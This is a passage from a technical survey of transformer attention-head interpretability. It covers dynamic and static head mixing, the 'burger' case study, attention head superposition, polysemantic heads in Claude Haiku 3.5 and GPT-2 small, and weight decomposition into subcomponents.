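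Elhelo and Geva read an OV circuit by multiplying it on both sides by the matrices that translate between tokens and vectors. This gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, where each entry measures how strongly attending to one token promotes another. The calculation works for a matrix of any rank, so it applies unchanged to M_b, and one can make a similar table for C_b. Applying the test for country-capital heads from section 1 to these tables would show whether effective heads have recognizable functions as often as ordinary heads do.

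No one appears to have published an analysis of the effective heads obtained by folding the mixing matrices of a trained model with static mixing. The closest work is a case study by Xiao and colleagues of their model with input-dependent mixing. In the input text, Michelle has a burger, two other people have a papaya and a cannon, and Michelle owns "a kind of" something. The model has to supply "food".

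A gradient-based method showed that head 11 in layer 16 contributed most to the right answer. Passing tokens through the weights confirmed that its OV circuit turns objects into their categories. Before mixing, the head attended mainly to "cannon". Heads 2 and 17 in the same layer attended to "burger", and mixing passed their attention weights to head 11, which then attended mostly to "burger".

They describe the result as a new head that combines the QK circuits of heads 2 and 17 with the OV circuit of head 11. This description treats the value head as the unit, with attention that comes from other heads. If the effective heads are the units instead, softmax heads 2 and 17 attend to "burger", and each writes the word's category along with whatever else its own OV circuit extracts. Both accounts describe the same computation, but the first is shorter because the OV circuit of head 11 has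 one clear function, while M_2 and M_17 would each be a blend. This is one example from a model whose mixing changes with the text, but it suggests that researchers who study a model with static mixing should examine its value heads as well as its effective heads, even though only the effective heads have a single attention pattern each.

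## What changes when the mixing depends on the input?

In the burger example, head 11 received attention from heads 2 and 17 for one particular pair of words. A static mixing matrix would make the same transfer for every pair of words in every text. The model uses Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention, introduced by Xiao and colleagues in 2024, which computes a separate mixing matrix for each query-key pair. Such a layer has no fixed effective heads, but a researcher can still trace what each head received on a given text.

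### A mixing matrix for every pair of tokens

A layer with 32 heads produces 32 scores for each pair of tokens. Static mixing multiplies this row of numbers by one learned 32-by-32 matrix. Dynamic mixing multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the vectors at query position i and key position j:

P(i, j) = I + U_i V_i + diag(g_i) + U'_j V'_j + diag(g'_j)

The identity matrix I is a skip connection that passes on each head's own signal unchanged. U_i is a 32-by-2 matrix and V_i is a 2-by-32 matrix, so their product has rank at most two, and we can think of it as two channels. Each channel sums the heads' signals, weighted by a column of U_i, and distributes the result to the heads according to a row of V_i. The gate g_i has one number between −1 and 1 for each head, which strengthens or weakens that head's own signal. The last two terms work the same way but depend on the key position.

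A small neural network computes U_i and V_i from the layer's input at position i. A linear map followed by tanh computes the gate, so the gate's values lie between −1 and 1. The layer mixes once before the softmax and once after it, with separately learned weights.

Suppose three heads give a token attention weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and only one channel is active. The channel adds half of head 1's weight to half of head 2's, giving 0.55. It then adds 0.2 times this sum to head 1, nothing to head 2 and 0.9 times the sum to head 3. A gate of −0.5 also removes half of head 1's original weight. The new weights are 0.41, 0.5 and 0.595, so head 3 now draws on a token to which it had given little weight. The channel and the gate may be quite different for the next token.

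This construction saves a great deal of memory. A text of 2,048 tokens has about 4.2 million pairs of positions, so full matrices would hold 4.3 billion numbers at each of the two mixing points in a layer. The channels and gates need only 160 numbers for each query position and 160 for each key position, or about 655,000 in total. They also limit the exchange between heads to at most four channels for any pair of tokens, so a researcher can read four lists of senders and four lists of receivers instead of 992 off-diagonal entries.

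### Why no fixed set of effective heads reproduces the layer

We can still fold the mixing matrix into the heads, but the result now differs from pair to pair. The mixed score of softmax head b is

L_b(j) = x_iᵀ C_b(i, j) x_j,  where C_b(i, j) = Σ_a P(i, j)[a, b] A_a

No single matrix can replace C_b(i, j). With a fixed QK circuit C, the difference between the scores of two tokens is x_iᵀ C (x_j − x_k), which doubles when x_i doubles. With dynamic mixing, doubling x_i also changes the gates. If a gate's input rises from 0.5 to 1, the factor on the head's own score rises from 1 + tanh(0.5) = 1.46 to 1 + tanh(1) = 1.76, and the difference between the two scores grows by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2. A set of fixed heads could at best approximate this behavior. Xiao and colleagues likewise note that their equivalence theorems hold only for static mixing.

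Much of the layer stays fixed, however. Value head c writes B_c x_j from token j in every text, so the exact sum over value heads from section 5 still holds. The OV circuits B_c keep the rank of ordinary heads, which is at most 128 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The original QK circuits A_a also stay the same. The text determines how the layer combines the QK circuits and which OV circuits receive the resulting attention.

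Value heads are therefore still separable. Identifiability is an open question, because the theorems from section 1 assume that each head's scoring rule stays the same for all texts.

### An early version that helped only in pretraining

Input-dependent mixing goes back to the appendix of the original talking-heads paper. Shazeer and colleagues added input-dependent terms to P_l and P_w, using a linear map to generate a full matrix from each query vector and another from each key vector. The table compares T5 with and without these terms. SQuAD is a question-answering test, and GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

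| Heads | Mixing | Log-perplexity | SQuAD | GLUE average | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Static | 1.641 | 91.38 | 84.42 | 0.18 |
| 12 | Dynamic | 1.595 | 90.17 | 83.81 | 0.36 |
| 24 | Static | 1.624 | 91.83 | 84.75 | 0.22 |
| 24 | Dynamic | 1.587 | 90.17 | 83.25 | 0.53 |

The paper reports no improvement on these tasks, which understates the decline. With 24 heads, the GLUE average fell by 1.5 points, while repeated runs of the original T5 had a standard deviation of only about 0.24. With dynamic mixing in the encoder alone, the SQuAD score rose slightly compared with static mixing, from 91.63 to 91.99, but the GLUE average still fell by 0.4 points. Mixing that adapts to the text can evidently improve the prediction of missing words without making the model more useful after further training.

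Generating full matrices also takes more parameters. In a layer with 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 entries, the maps that generate them would need about 16.8 million parameters, compared with about 2.7 million for the channels and gates of the 2024 design.

### How much of the gain needs input dependence?

Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of their design separately in a 405-million-parameter model trained on seven billion tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

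| Mixing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 11.68 |
| Static matrices only | 11.17 |
| Gates only | 11.31 |
| Channels only | 10.95 |
| Channels and gates (the standard design) | 10.83 |
| Static matrices, channels and gates | 10.79 |
| Standard design, query side only | 10.89 |
| Standard design, key side only | 10.91 |
| Standard design, before the softmax only | 11.54 |
| Standard design, after the softmax only | 11.05 |

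Static matrices alone provide 57 percent of the largest improvement, so input dependence adds substantially to the gain but is not its main source. Gates alone also help considerably, even though they pass nothing from one head to another, so some of what dynamic mixing achieves is better described as strengthening or weakening individual heads.

Mixing only after the softmax achieves about three quarters of the standard design's gain, much as P_w did in T5, while mixing only before it achieves about a sixth. The difference matters for interpretability because a layer that mixes only after the softmax leaves each softmax head with a fixed QK circuit. The number of channels matters little. Perplexity was 10.87 with one channel per side instead of two, and using more than two did not help.

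The comparison with the ordinary model is flawed because half the layers of the dynamic models attend only to the nearest 256 tokens, and the paper gives no perplexity for an ordinary model with the same restriction. The restriction probably explains little of the gain, since applying it to three quarters of the layers instead of half changed the dynamic model's perplexity only from 10.83 to 10.78.

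The improvement held up in larger models. Xiao and colleagues retrained two sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, with dynamic mixing. At 6.9 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.29 to 5.95, and average accuracy on eleven sets of test questions rose from 55.1 to 56.7 percent. Both results were slightly better than those of the ordinary 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which had a perplexity of 6.01 and an accuracy of 56.5 percent. Unlike in T5, better prediction came with better performance on tasks. The retrained models also normalize queries and keys, which the originals do not, so the mixing may not account for all of the improvement.

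### Tasks that need new combinations of circuits

An ordinary head always pairs the same QK circuit with the same OV circuit. If a model needs five ways of choosing a word and four ways of transforming it, covering every combination takes 20 ordinary heads. A layer that can combine circuits freely needs only five QK circuits and four OV circuits.

Xiao and colleagues built 74 small tasks around this idea, with 888 examples in total. In one task, the model reads which city attracts each of three people and must name the country that one of them yearns for. In others, it must give the category of an object that someone owns, or the opposite of the one adjective that differs from the rest. Each prompt contained several solved examples. The ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia answered 31.9 percent correctly, and the version with dynamic mixing answered 39.0 percent correctly.

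This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. An ordinary transformer can split the two steps between layers, fetching the object first and converting it into its category later, which may be how Pythia solves nearly a third of the examples. The model with dynamic mixing is also better at prediction in general. The paper doesn't report results for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which would have been a fairer comparison because it predicts text about equally well. It also doesn't test a model with static mixing, which would have shown whether the tasks require input-dependent mixing. The tasks partly motivated the design, so they are not an independent test of it.

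### What has followed since 2024

*MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, lets each layer read a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights computed from the current token. Queries, keys, values and the residual stream each get their own weighted sum. At 405 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from the same baseline of 11.68 to 10.83, matching dynamic head mixing, and redistributing parameters between layers lowered it further to 10.77. Fixed weights lowered it only to 11.27. Heads within a layer do not exchange signals in this design, so input-dependent connections can help about as much between layers as between heads. Each head's QK and OV circuits are fixed again, but interpreting them is still difficult because the vectors they act on depend on a mixture of earlier layers that changes with the input.

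Later work on heads mostly returned to learned weights that stay the same for every input. Peng et al. and Duvvuri et al. chose static mixing before the attention step, and Zhou et al. chose shared transformations. All three papers emphasize compatibility with FlashAttention, which is hard to achieve when the mixing matrix changes with every pair of tokens.

Small-scale comparisons from October 2026 cast some doubt on the advantage of dynamic mixing over static mixing. *Data-Adaptive Mahalanobis Metric Learning for Cross-Head Attention in Transformers* reports an average loss on English–German translation of 5.237 for talking-heads attention and 5.246 for Xiao and colleagues' method. On a task of writing sentences from given words, the losses were 5.229 and 5.275. These models are far smaller than the retrained Pythia models, and dynamic mixing may need more data to improve on static mixing.

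Results on image classification conflict too. In the 2026 paper, dynamic mixing scored 67.9 percent against 69.0 for ordinary attention after 100 passes through the ImageNet training images, but 81.7 against 79.5 after 500. In earlier work by Xiao and colleagues with a model of the same size, the lead over ordinary attention shrank with longer training, from 2.8 points after 90 passes to 0.3 after 300.

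The 2026 paper also proposes a method in which a network generates the QK circuits from the average of the text's token vectors. The network produces a block of numbers for each pair of heads, and each head uses the sum of its row of blocks. The network could produce each sum directly, and no head uses another head's queries, keys or scores. The method therefore tests input-dependent QK circuits rather than mixing, although the paper presents it as interaction between heads. Its lower losses on Wikipedia text also need caution, because the average in the paper's formula covers the whole text. In a model that predicts text from left to right, this would reveal something about the words it has yet to predict.

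### The burger example, step by step

The case study by Xiao and colleagues is the most detailed account of what dynamic mixing does inside a trained model. To complete "Michelle owns a kind of" with "food", the model has to retrieve information from the earlier word "burger" at the final "of" and convert the object into its category.

The gradient-based method that singled out head 11 is Integrated Gradients. It moves a component's value gradually from a baseline to its actual level and adds up how strongly the answer responds at each step.

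Xiao and colleagues then examined the OV circuits of heads 11, 2 and 17 without using the text. They passed a word through the model's first feed-forward layer and each head's OV circuit, and looked at the ten vocabulary items that the result promoted most. Only head 11 turned objects into their categories. Head 2 tended to copy the word it was given.

Head 11 used "burger" even though its own attention had gone mainly to "cannon". To find out how, Xiao and colleagues compared the attention from "of" to "burger" before and after the second mixing step and split the change into the terms of P(i, j). The largest contribution came from the channels computed at the key position, "burger". These channels collected attention mostly from heads 2 and 17, which had both attended to the right word, and distributed it to several heads, including head 11, which then attended most to "burger". The weights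 that collect attention from heads 2 and 17 were generally larger at nouns such as "burger" and "Michelle" than at words such as "kind".

The same channels also increased head 2's attention to "burger", which could have been harmful because a head that copies would promote "burger" as the answer. The gate computed from "of" had a negative value for head 2, which reduced its attention. Xiao and colleagues suggest that "of", right after "a kind", carries the information that the text calls for a category rather than a copy. In their account, the attended word determined which attention to share, and the current word determined which head to suppress.

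The evidence for several of these steps is weaker than this account suggests. The analysis covers one example, from a task that Xiao and colleagues designed with this mechanism in mind. They inferred head 11's importance from gradients and do not report blocking the transfer from heads 2 and 17 to test whether "food" became less likely. Other heads also received the shared attention, and the paper does not trace its effect on them.

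The case study also analyzes only the mixing after the softmax. The model mixed the scores before the softmax too, so the attention weights of heads 2 and 17 may themselves have combined several QK circuits. The evidence therefore shows only that head 11 borrowed those attention weights, not that it borrowed "the QK circuits of heads 2 and 17".

### A stable OV circuit with changing attention

The case study can be read as evidence that input-dependent mixing makes heads harder to interpret. Nobody could have predicted from head 11's own QK circuit that it would use "burger". A label based on the head's attention in this text might not hold in another, where different tokens could connect it to different heads. Attention in ordinary transformers also depends on context, and an induction head relies on information that a head in an earlier layer has written, but the induction head's scoring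 rule is fixed and visible in its weights. The rule for head 11's final attention involves all 32 heads and the networks that generate the mixing.

The more hopeful reading is that head 11's OV circuit had a function that was visible in its weights in advance, and the head performed it once it received the right attention. The borrowing was also simple enough to trace to two main senders. Dynamic mixing might even encourage such specialization, because a head that converts objects into categories doesn't also have to find the right object in every kind of sentence.

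I find the hopeful reading convincing for this example, but it doesn't establish that head 11 is interpretable. The weight analysis shows that head 11 can produce categories but doesn't rule out other functions, so the head may still be polysemantic. The description also covers only what the head writes. To find out where it attends, one has to run the model and inspect the mixing on each text.

How serious this is depends on how much the mixing matrices vary on ordinary text. If they stay close to their average, researchers could fold that average into the heads to get nearly correct effective heads. If they switch between a few recurring patterns, such as a channel from heads 2 and 17 that is active at nouns, researchers could list the patterns and describe each head under each one. If they vary without a clear pattern, each explanation would hold for only one text. Xiao and colleagues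 released their trained models, so researchers could measure the variation directly. They could also remove the transfer to head 11 across all 888 examples and check whether accuracy falls mainly on tasks that ask for categories. No one appears to have published either experiment.

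## Do heads work as separate units in ordinary transformers?

Input-dependent mixing is an obvious reason why head 11 was hard to interpret in the burger example. To judge how much of the difficulty comes from mixing, we need to know how easy heads are to interpret in ordinary transformers. If those heads share functions or perform several each, mixing can't be the only obstacle to interpreting heads one at a time.

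When heads share a job, a description of any one of them leaves out part of the mechanism. This problem is different from polysemanticity, which section 1 introduced.

### A condition that neither head computes alone

The idea that an attention layer might hold more operations than it has heads goes back to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). In it, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". They chose rules with the same earlier token but different predictions, like the section 1 examples "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head makes errors on such rules.

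When the data contained more of these conflicting rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads. The three researchers called this attention head superposition, by analogy with networks that represent more concepts than they have neurons. They warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading, but they didn't yet know how the heads together produced the right answer.

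Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains the algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. Suppose the model should predict 4 when the current token is 1, and 5 when it is 2, but only if 0 appeared earlier. Call one head the predictor and the other the canceler. The predictor always attends to the current token, and raises the next-token score of 4 after 1 and of 5 after 2, whether or not 0 has appeared. The canceler attends to 0 if it is there, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, the canceler attends to the current token and subtracts what the predictor added. If the predictor adds 10, the next-token score of 4 after a 1 works out as follows:

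| | Predictor adds | Canceler attends to | Canceler adds | Total for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 appeared earlier | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 0 did not appear | +10 | the current token | −10 | 0 |

Someone who examined only the predictor would describe it as "after 1, predict 4", but the model does not behave that way. The canceler never raises any prediction. If someone removed it, the model would predict 4 after every 1, and they might conclude that the canceler corrects errors, when it is half of the mechanism for the rule.

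Two heads of this kind can handle a large number of conflicting rules with zero loss, so the model never had to fit many operations into too few heads. Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. The example still matters for interpreting heads one at a time, because only the sum of the two heads' contributions gives the correct prediction. In trained models, the heads divided the skip-trigrams between them instead of taking one role each, as they do in the algorithm.

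### Two heads where one would do

In another toy task, the answer depends on two earlier tokens. The context contains two signal tokens, each from 1 to 4, among irrelevant ones. The model has to identify the pair regardless of order, so there are ten possible answers, including repeats such as 3 and 3. A one-layer model with two heads learns to do this perfectly by giving the heads roughly opposite priorities. The first head attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. For the second head, the order is 1, 4, 3, 2.

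Because of these preferences, each head carries information about tokens it does not attend to. If the first head attends to a 3, the context can't contain a 2, so the head can promote every pair that includes 3 except 2+3. In idealized form, the heads work like this:

| Signal tokens | First head attends to | It promotes | Second head attends to | It promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 1+3, 3+3, 3+4 | 4 | 2+4, 3+4, 4+4 |
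| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1+4, 4+4 | 1 | 1+1, 1+2, 1+3, 1+4 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 1+3, 3+3, 3+4 | 3 | 2+3, 3+3 |

Only the correct pair gets support from both heads. In most cases, neither head could determine the answer alone, so this looks like a good example of a task that needs two heads.

But one head that attends equally to both signal tokens would be enough. Each token contributes 2 to the next-token score of every pair that combines it with a different token, and 3 to the pair that repeats it. The head averages the two tokens' contributions. For a context with 3 and 4, the average is 2 for 3+4, 1.5 for 3+3 and 4+4, and at most 1 for any other pair. For a context with two 3s, 3+3 gets 3 and the next best pair gets 2. The correct pair always scores highest, and multiplying all the scores by a constant can make its lead as large as needed. The head needs only four value dimensions, enough to tell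 the four signal tokens apart.

The task is therefore weak evidence for superposition, which is supposed to arise when a layer has too few heads for its work. It is better evidence that training can spread a job over several heads simply because they are available, since two-head models learned the opposite preferences even when each head had enough dimensions to solve the task alone.

### When the task fixes only the sum

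*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, studies this freedom in a setting where researchers know exactly what the model should compute. The training sequences come from the independent hidden processes mentioned in section 1. To predict these sequences, the model has to keep a running estimate of each process. The transformers represent these estimates in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream, so they can update one estimate without disturbing the others. Even with this separation in the residual stream, the heads need not divide up by process.

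The reason is that the layer adds up the heads' outputs. Let a_h(j) be the attention weight that head h gives to token j, and let β_hA be the strength with which its OV circuit writes into the subspace for hidden process A. If the heads' contributions to that subspace differ only in strength, the layer's total use of token j for process A is

E_A(j) = Σ_h β_hA a_h(j)

The task determines only this total. Here is a constructed example of two layers that have the same totals for three earlier tokens:

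| Layer | Head | Attention weights | Strength on A | Strength on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 1 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialized | 2 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shared | 2 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In both layers, the three tokens contribute 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 to the estimate of process A, and 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 to the estimate of process B. In the shared layer, neither head's attention map matches either set of contributions. The independence theorem doesn't rule out this mismatch, for the reason given in section 1.

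The study proposes a measure for such cases, effective subspace attention, which combines attention patterns with what the OV circuits write into a given subspace. In this example it would correspond to E_A(j) and E_B(j), which are the same for both layers although the heat maps differ. The measure can recover a precise, theoretically predicted computation from heads that look uninterpretable individually, but researchers have to know which subspaces to examine. The theory identifies them in the artificial task, whereas the underlying features in a language model are unknown. A head that seems unreadable there might therefore be doing several jobs, be one part of a shared mechanism, or only look unreadable because the researcher divided up the layer in the wrong way.

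The study describes three regimes, in which each head specializes in one hidden process, several heads combine to serve a single process, or one head contributes to several processes. Which regime emerges depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process that generates the data.

The spectrum is a set of eigenvalues that govern, among other things, how quickly the influence of a hidden process's past fades. *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) describes attention as dividing up belief updates according to this spectrum. An idealized calculation suggests how this could lead heads to share work. Suppose a hidden two-state process stays in its current state 85 percent of the time. Each step multiplies the value of evidence about its state by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so tokens at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 should count in proportion to 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34.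 A second process switches states 85 percent of the time. Evidence that it was in one state a step ago is evidence that it is now in the other, so its factor is −0.7 and the tokens should count in proportion to 1, −0.7, 0.49 and −0.34.

No single head can follow the second pattern, because attention weights are positive. Two heads can, if one attends to even distances and the other attends to odd distances and writes with a minus sign. The same two heads can also handle the first process if both write to its subspace with a plus sign, so each head works on both processes. With three heads, the layer could give the first process its own head. If two processes each stay in their states 85 percent of the time, one head can handle both, since they need the same attention pattern. Exact belief updates are not simple weighted sums, so this arithmetic is only a guide, but it suggests that a head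 with several jobs can be an efficient solution rather than a sign that training went wrong.

The influence of training is easier to see in a simpler task, where a single token carries the signal. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) shows in a theoretical model of this task that no head specializes at first. Later, different heads align with different parts of the signal one after another, so how separate the heads look can depend on when training stops. The paper also notes that in practice many heads stay redundant and learn similar representations.

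### Do heads in language models share jobs?

Evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that some basic attention operations are spread over several heads, but as of May 2026 they knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real model. They would be convinced by a behavior that is hard to interpret from any single head but clear from a few heads that attend between the same tokens. They don't count a known group of heads that together compute where to break a line of text, because each of those heads can be interpreted by itself.

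*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) adds to the suspicion. It splits a trained language model's weights into small components and finds that the components of its attention layers usually span several heads. One behavior it examines is attention to the previous token, which researchers often treat as the job of a single head. This is good evidence that language models spread work across heads, but it may not meet the stricter standard of Luger and colleagues, because a component could span three heads that all attend to the previous token and are each easy to describe. Some researchers already take attention superposition seriously enough to build methods around it. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a replacement for attention layers specifically to deal with it.

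### A head that measures lines and joins split years

There is clearer evidence that one head can do several jobs. Luger and colleagues built an interactive tool for viewing a head's behavior across a broad range of text, and used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older Anthropic language model. They re-examined an early-layer head that previous research had described as computing line width. At the end of a line, this head attends from the newline token to the previous newline and computes the line's length, with help from character-counting heads one layer down.

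On ordinary text, the head also attended from later to earlier pieces of years and long words that the tokenizer had split into several tokens. For example, it attended from "776" back to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability". Line widths, years and split words accounted for most of the cases in which the head was active.

These tokens look different, but they could still produce similar vectors inside the head, which would then have only one job. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where the head's output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the newlines, years and split words formed separate clusters. They treat such clusters as a hint, not proof, because the directions with the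 most variation may have no effect on the attention scores.

A further test broke the attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to recognizable properties. In the pairs for years, one feature meant "current token is 1" and the other represented the particular three-digit ending. Neither these features nor the attention maps suggested that the head would treat some years between 1000 and 1999 differently from others. But when different years were tried in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A short label such as "joins split years" can therefore describe a head's behavior correctly but be wrong about when it occurs.

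Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head does several unrelated jobs. A more direct test, they say, would be to find weights for three separate heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original head's output. Nobody has yet run this test on the head.

An ordinary head that does several jobs can write along many directions, up to 64 in T5 base, and reserve different ones for different jobs. Later layers can then distinguish the jobs from that head's output alone. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it responds to both years and newlines, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without any superposition, although they haven't determined whether that is true of the line-width head. *Beyond Components* supports the general point by splitting heads into orthogonal directions and finding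 independent computations within a single head.

In models with mixing, the higher rank of an effective head's OV circuit leaves more room for the head to do unrelated jobs, as section 5 noted, but also more room to keep those jobs distinguishable.

### How many heads have several jobs?

Luger and colleagues picked the line-width head because its behaviors separated so cleanly, so it doesn't show how common such heads are. An earlier survey, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), tried to count them by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

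A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer on the stacked vector of all the heads' averaged values, before the multiplication by W_O. Each learned direction, or feature, therefore has 768 entries, and one can cut it into twelve pieces of 64 entries, one piece per head. If d_k is the piece that belongs to head k, that head's share of the feature is

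share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / Σ_m ‖d_m‖

where the bars stand for a vector's length. If one head's piece is 15 times as long as each of the other eleven, for example, its share is 15/26, or 58 percent. For every head, they took the ten features in which it had the largest share. They then looked at the text on which those features were most active and judged whether the ten had a common theme.

For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The researchers concluded that about 90 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different tasks. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Based on its features, head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10) appeared to both copy digits from earlier in the text and complete web addresses. The researchers built a set of artificial texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both sets, removing head 10.2 increased the loss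 the most.

The 90 percent figure could be off in either direction. Ten features are a small sample, so the survey may have missed further jobs for some of the 14 candidates, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't prove a head has only one. A head could also have a single job so abstract that its features look unrelated.

Claude Haiku 3.5 contains a plausible example of a head that works as a separate unit. Earlier research had found that this head selects the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that its OV circuit always copied content from the attended token. Its QK circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with positions where the model was about to repeat it. This happened in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and two-speaker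 dialogue.

Different features were active in each of these cases, so someone listing them might well have recorded several unrelated jobs. But when the researchers passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix, it was close to other features that mark content as relevant, even though these features were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. For the year features of the line-width head, the same calculation found only other year features. Principal component analysis also showed one continuous cloud for the answer-selection head, with no clusters. The researchers' best guess is that this head has one general job, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and lack a description precise enough to test on more text.

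Sparse autoencoders can add to the problem, because each feature writes along a single direction. A job that needs many directions, such as copying the token that followed the current one earlier in the text, gets split into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of these induction features, one for each copied token. A person can easily see that features such as "board comes next" belong together, but this is much harder to see for the features of a head like the one that selects answers.

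Even if the true figure is well below 90 percent, it matters for the comparison with mixing, because GPT-2 small has no mixing matrix. To find out whether mixing makes polysemantic heads more common, one would have to survey two comparable models, one with mixing and one without, by the same method. Applied directly to a talking-heads layer, the method would assign features to value heads, because the layer's values are divided by value head. To survey effective heads instead, one would have to change the method slightly by first computing each softmax head's contribution separately.

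### Heads that are good units

Some heads are worth studying separately. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which at first seem redundant. The features that Kissane and colleagues attributed to head 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match, of at least two repeated tokens, before it predicts the next one. They tested this on random repeated tokens by measuring how much each head attended to the token that should come next. Average attention for head 5.1 rose from less than 0.3 to more than 0.7 as the match grew longer, while head 5.5 already reached 0.7 with a short match.

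They then took real text with long matches and replaced one token, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Here each head can be described briefly on its own, and treating the pair as one unit would have hidden the difference.

Induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 are also fairly readable, though those in later layers match more loosely. Luger and colleagues describe one that attended from "gleam" to the newline after "dream" in a poem. Its QK circuit matched the vowel sound at the ends of the lines, rather than a token as in a standard induction head. Its OV circuit copied as in ordinary induction, promoting a new line.

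*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject in number. It scores each head on necessity (how much the behavior depends on it) and sufficiency (how much of the behavior it can support by itself). In every model, a small set of heads carried the information, and often one head scored above 50 percent on both measures, much higher than expected if the work were spread evenly over all the heads.

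But the leading heads changed during training. In the one-billion-parameter model, two heads in layer 15 accounted for almost all of the behavior early on. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the changes often continued after the behavior had stabilized. A finding about a particular head may therefore be true of a finished model but not of an earlier version that behaves the same way.

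A high score also doesn't rule out other ways for the model to reach the same result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* repeatedly searches one model for the parts that support a task, with a penalty for finding the same parts again. It found several structurally different sets that passed the usual tests for faithfulness, sparsity and completeness. Experiments that identify a leading head are therefore better evidence of what that head can do than of whether the model needs that particular head.

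Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 responds to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to a country, one of them foreign. In 98 percent of cases, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. They also saw the mechanism in the QK circuit. Before the head's query and key matrices are applied, a country's vector resembles those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. Afterward, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for others, so the head gives matching pairs low scores.

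On ordinary text, the same head was much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was again responding to a mismatch between countries. The word "a" doesn't refer to a country, but another head in an earlier layer had attended from it to the name of a Zambian charity and written features about Zambia at that position.

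## What can be studied in place of whole heads?

Researchers need a unit of study that can span several heads when those heads share a function, and one smaller than a head when a single head has several functions. They have tried splitting up a layer's weights without regard to heads, training thousands of simple heads to imitate the layer, and dividing each head into separate directions.

### Splitting the weights into subcomponents

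*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads its input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. Any matrix can be split into subcomponents in infinitely many ways, so the training procedure has to select one. A separate network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token. Training penalizes the use of many subcomponents and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded ones is partly or fully removed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the procedure tests random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

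Without this strict requirement, the method could produce a separate subcomponent for every text. Each would give the right output when used alone, but several used together would interfere with one another.

A subcomponent can span heads because the query matrices of a layer's heads form one stacked matrix, as do the key matrices. The model in the paper has six heads per layer, with 128 query entries each, so u_c has 768 entries. Write u_c^h for the piece that belongs to head h. Let u′_d and v′_d be the two directions of key subcomponent d. Leaving out position encoding and the constant scale, the score of head h is

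s_h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_d (u_c^h · u′_d^h) (v_c · x_i) (v′_d · x_j)

Each pair of subcomponents detects one property of the current token and one of the earlier token. The number u_c^h · u′_d^h determines how strongly the combination affects head h. All six heads use the same reading directions, so one pair can direct attention in several of them. In this model, rotary position encoding also makes the effect depend on the distance between the tokens.

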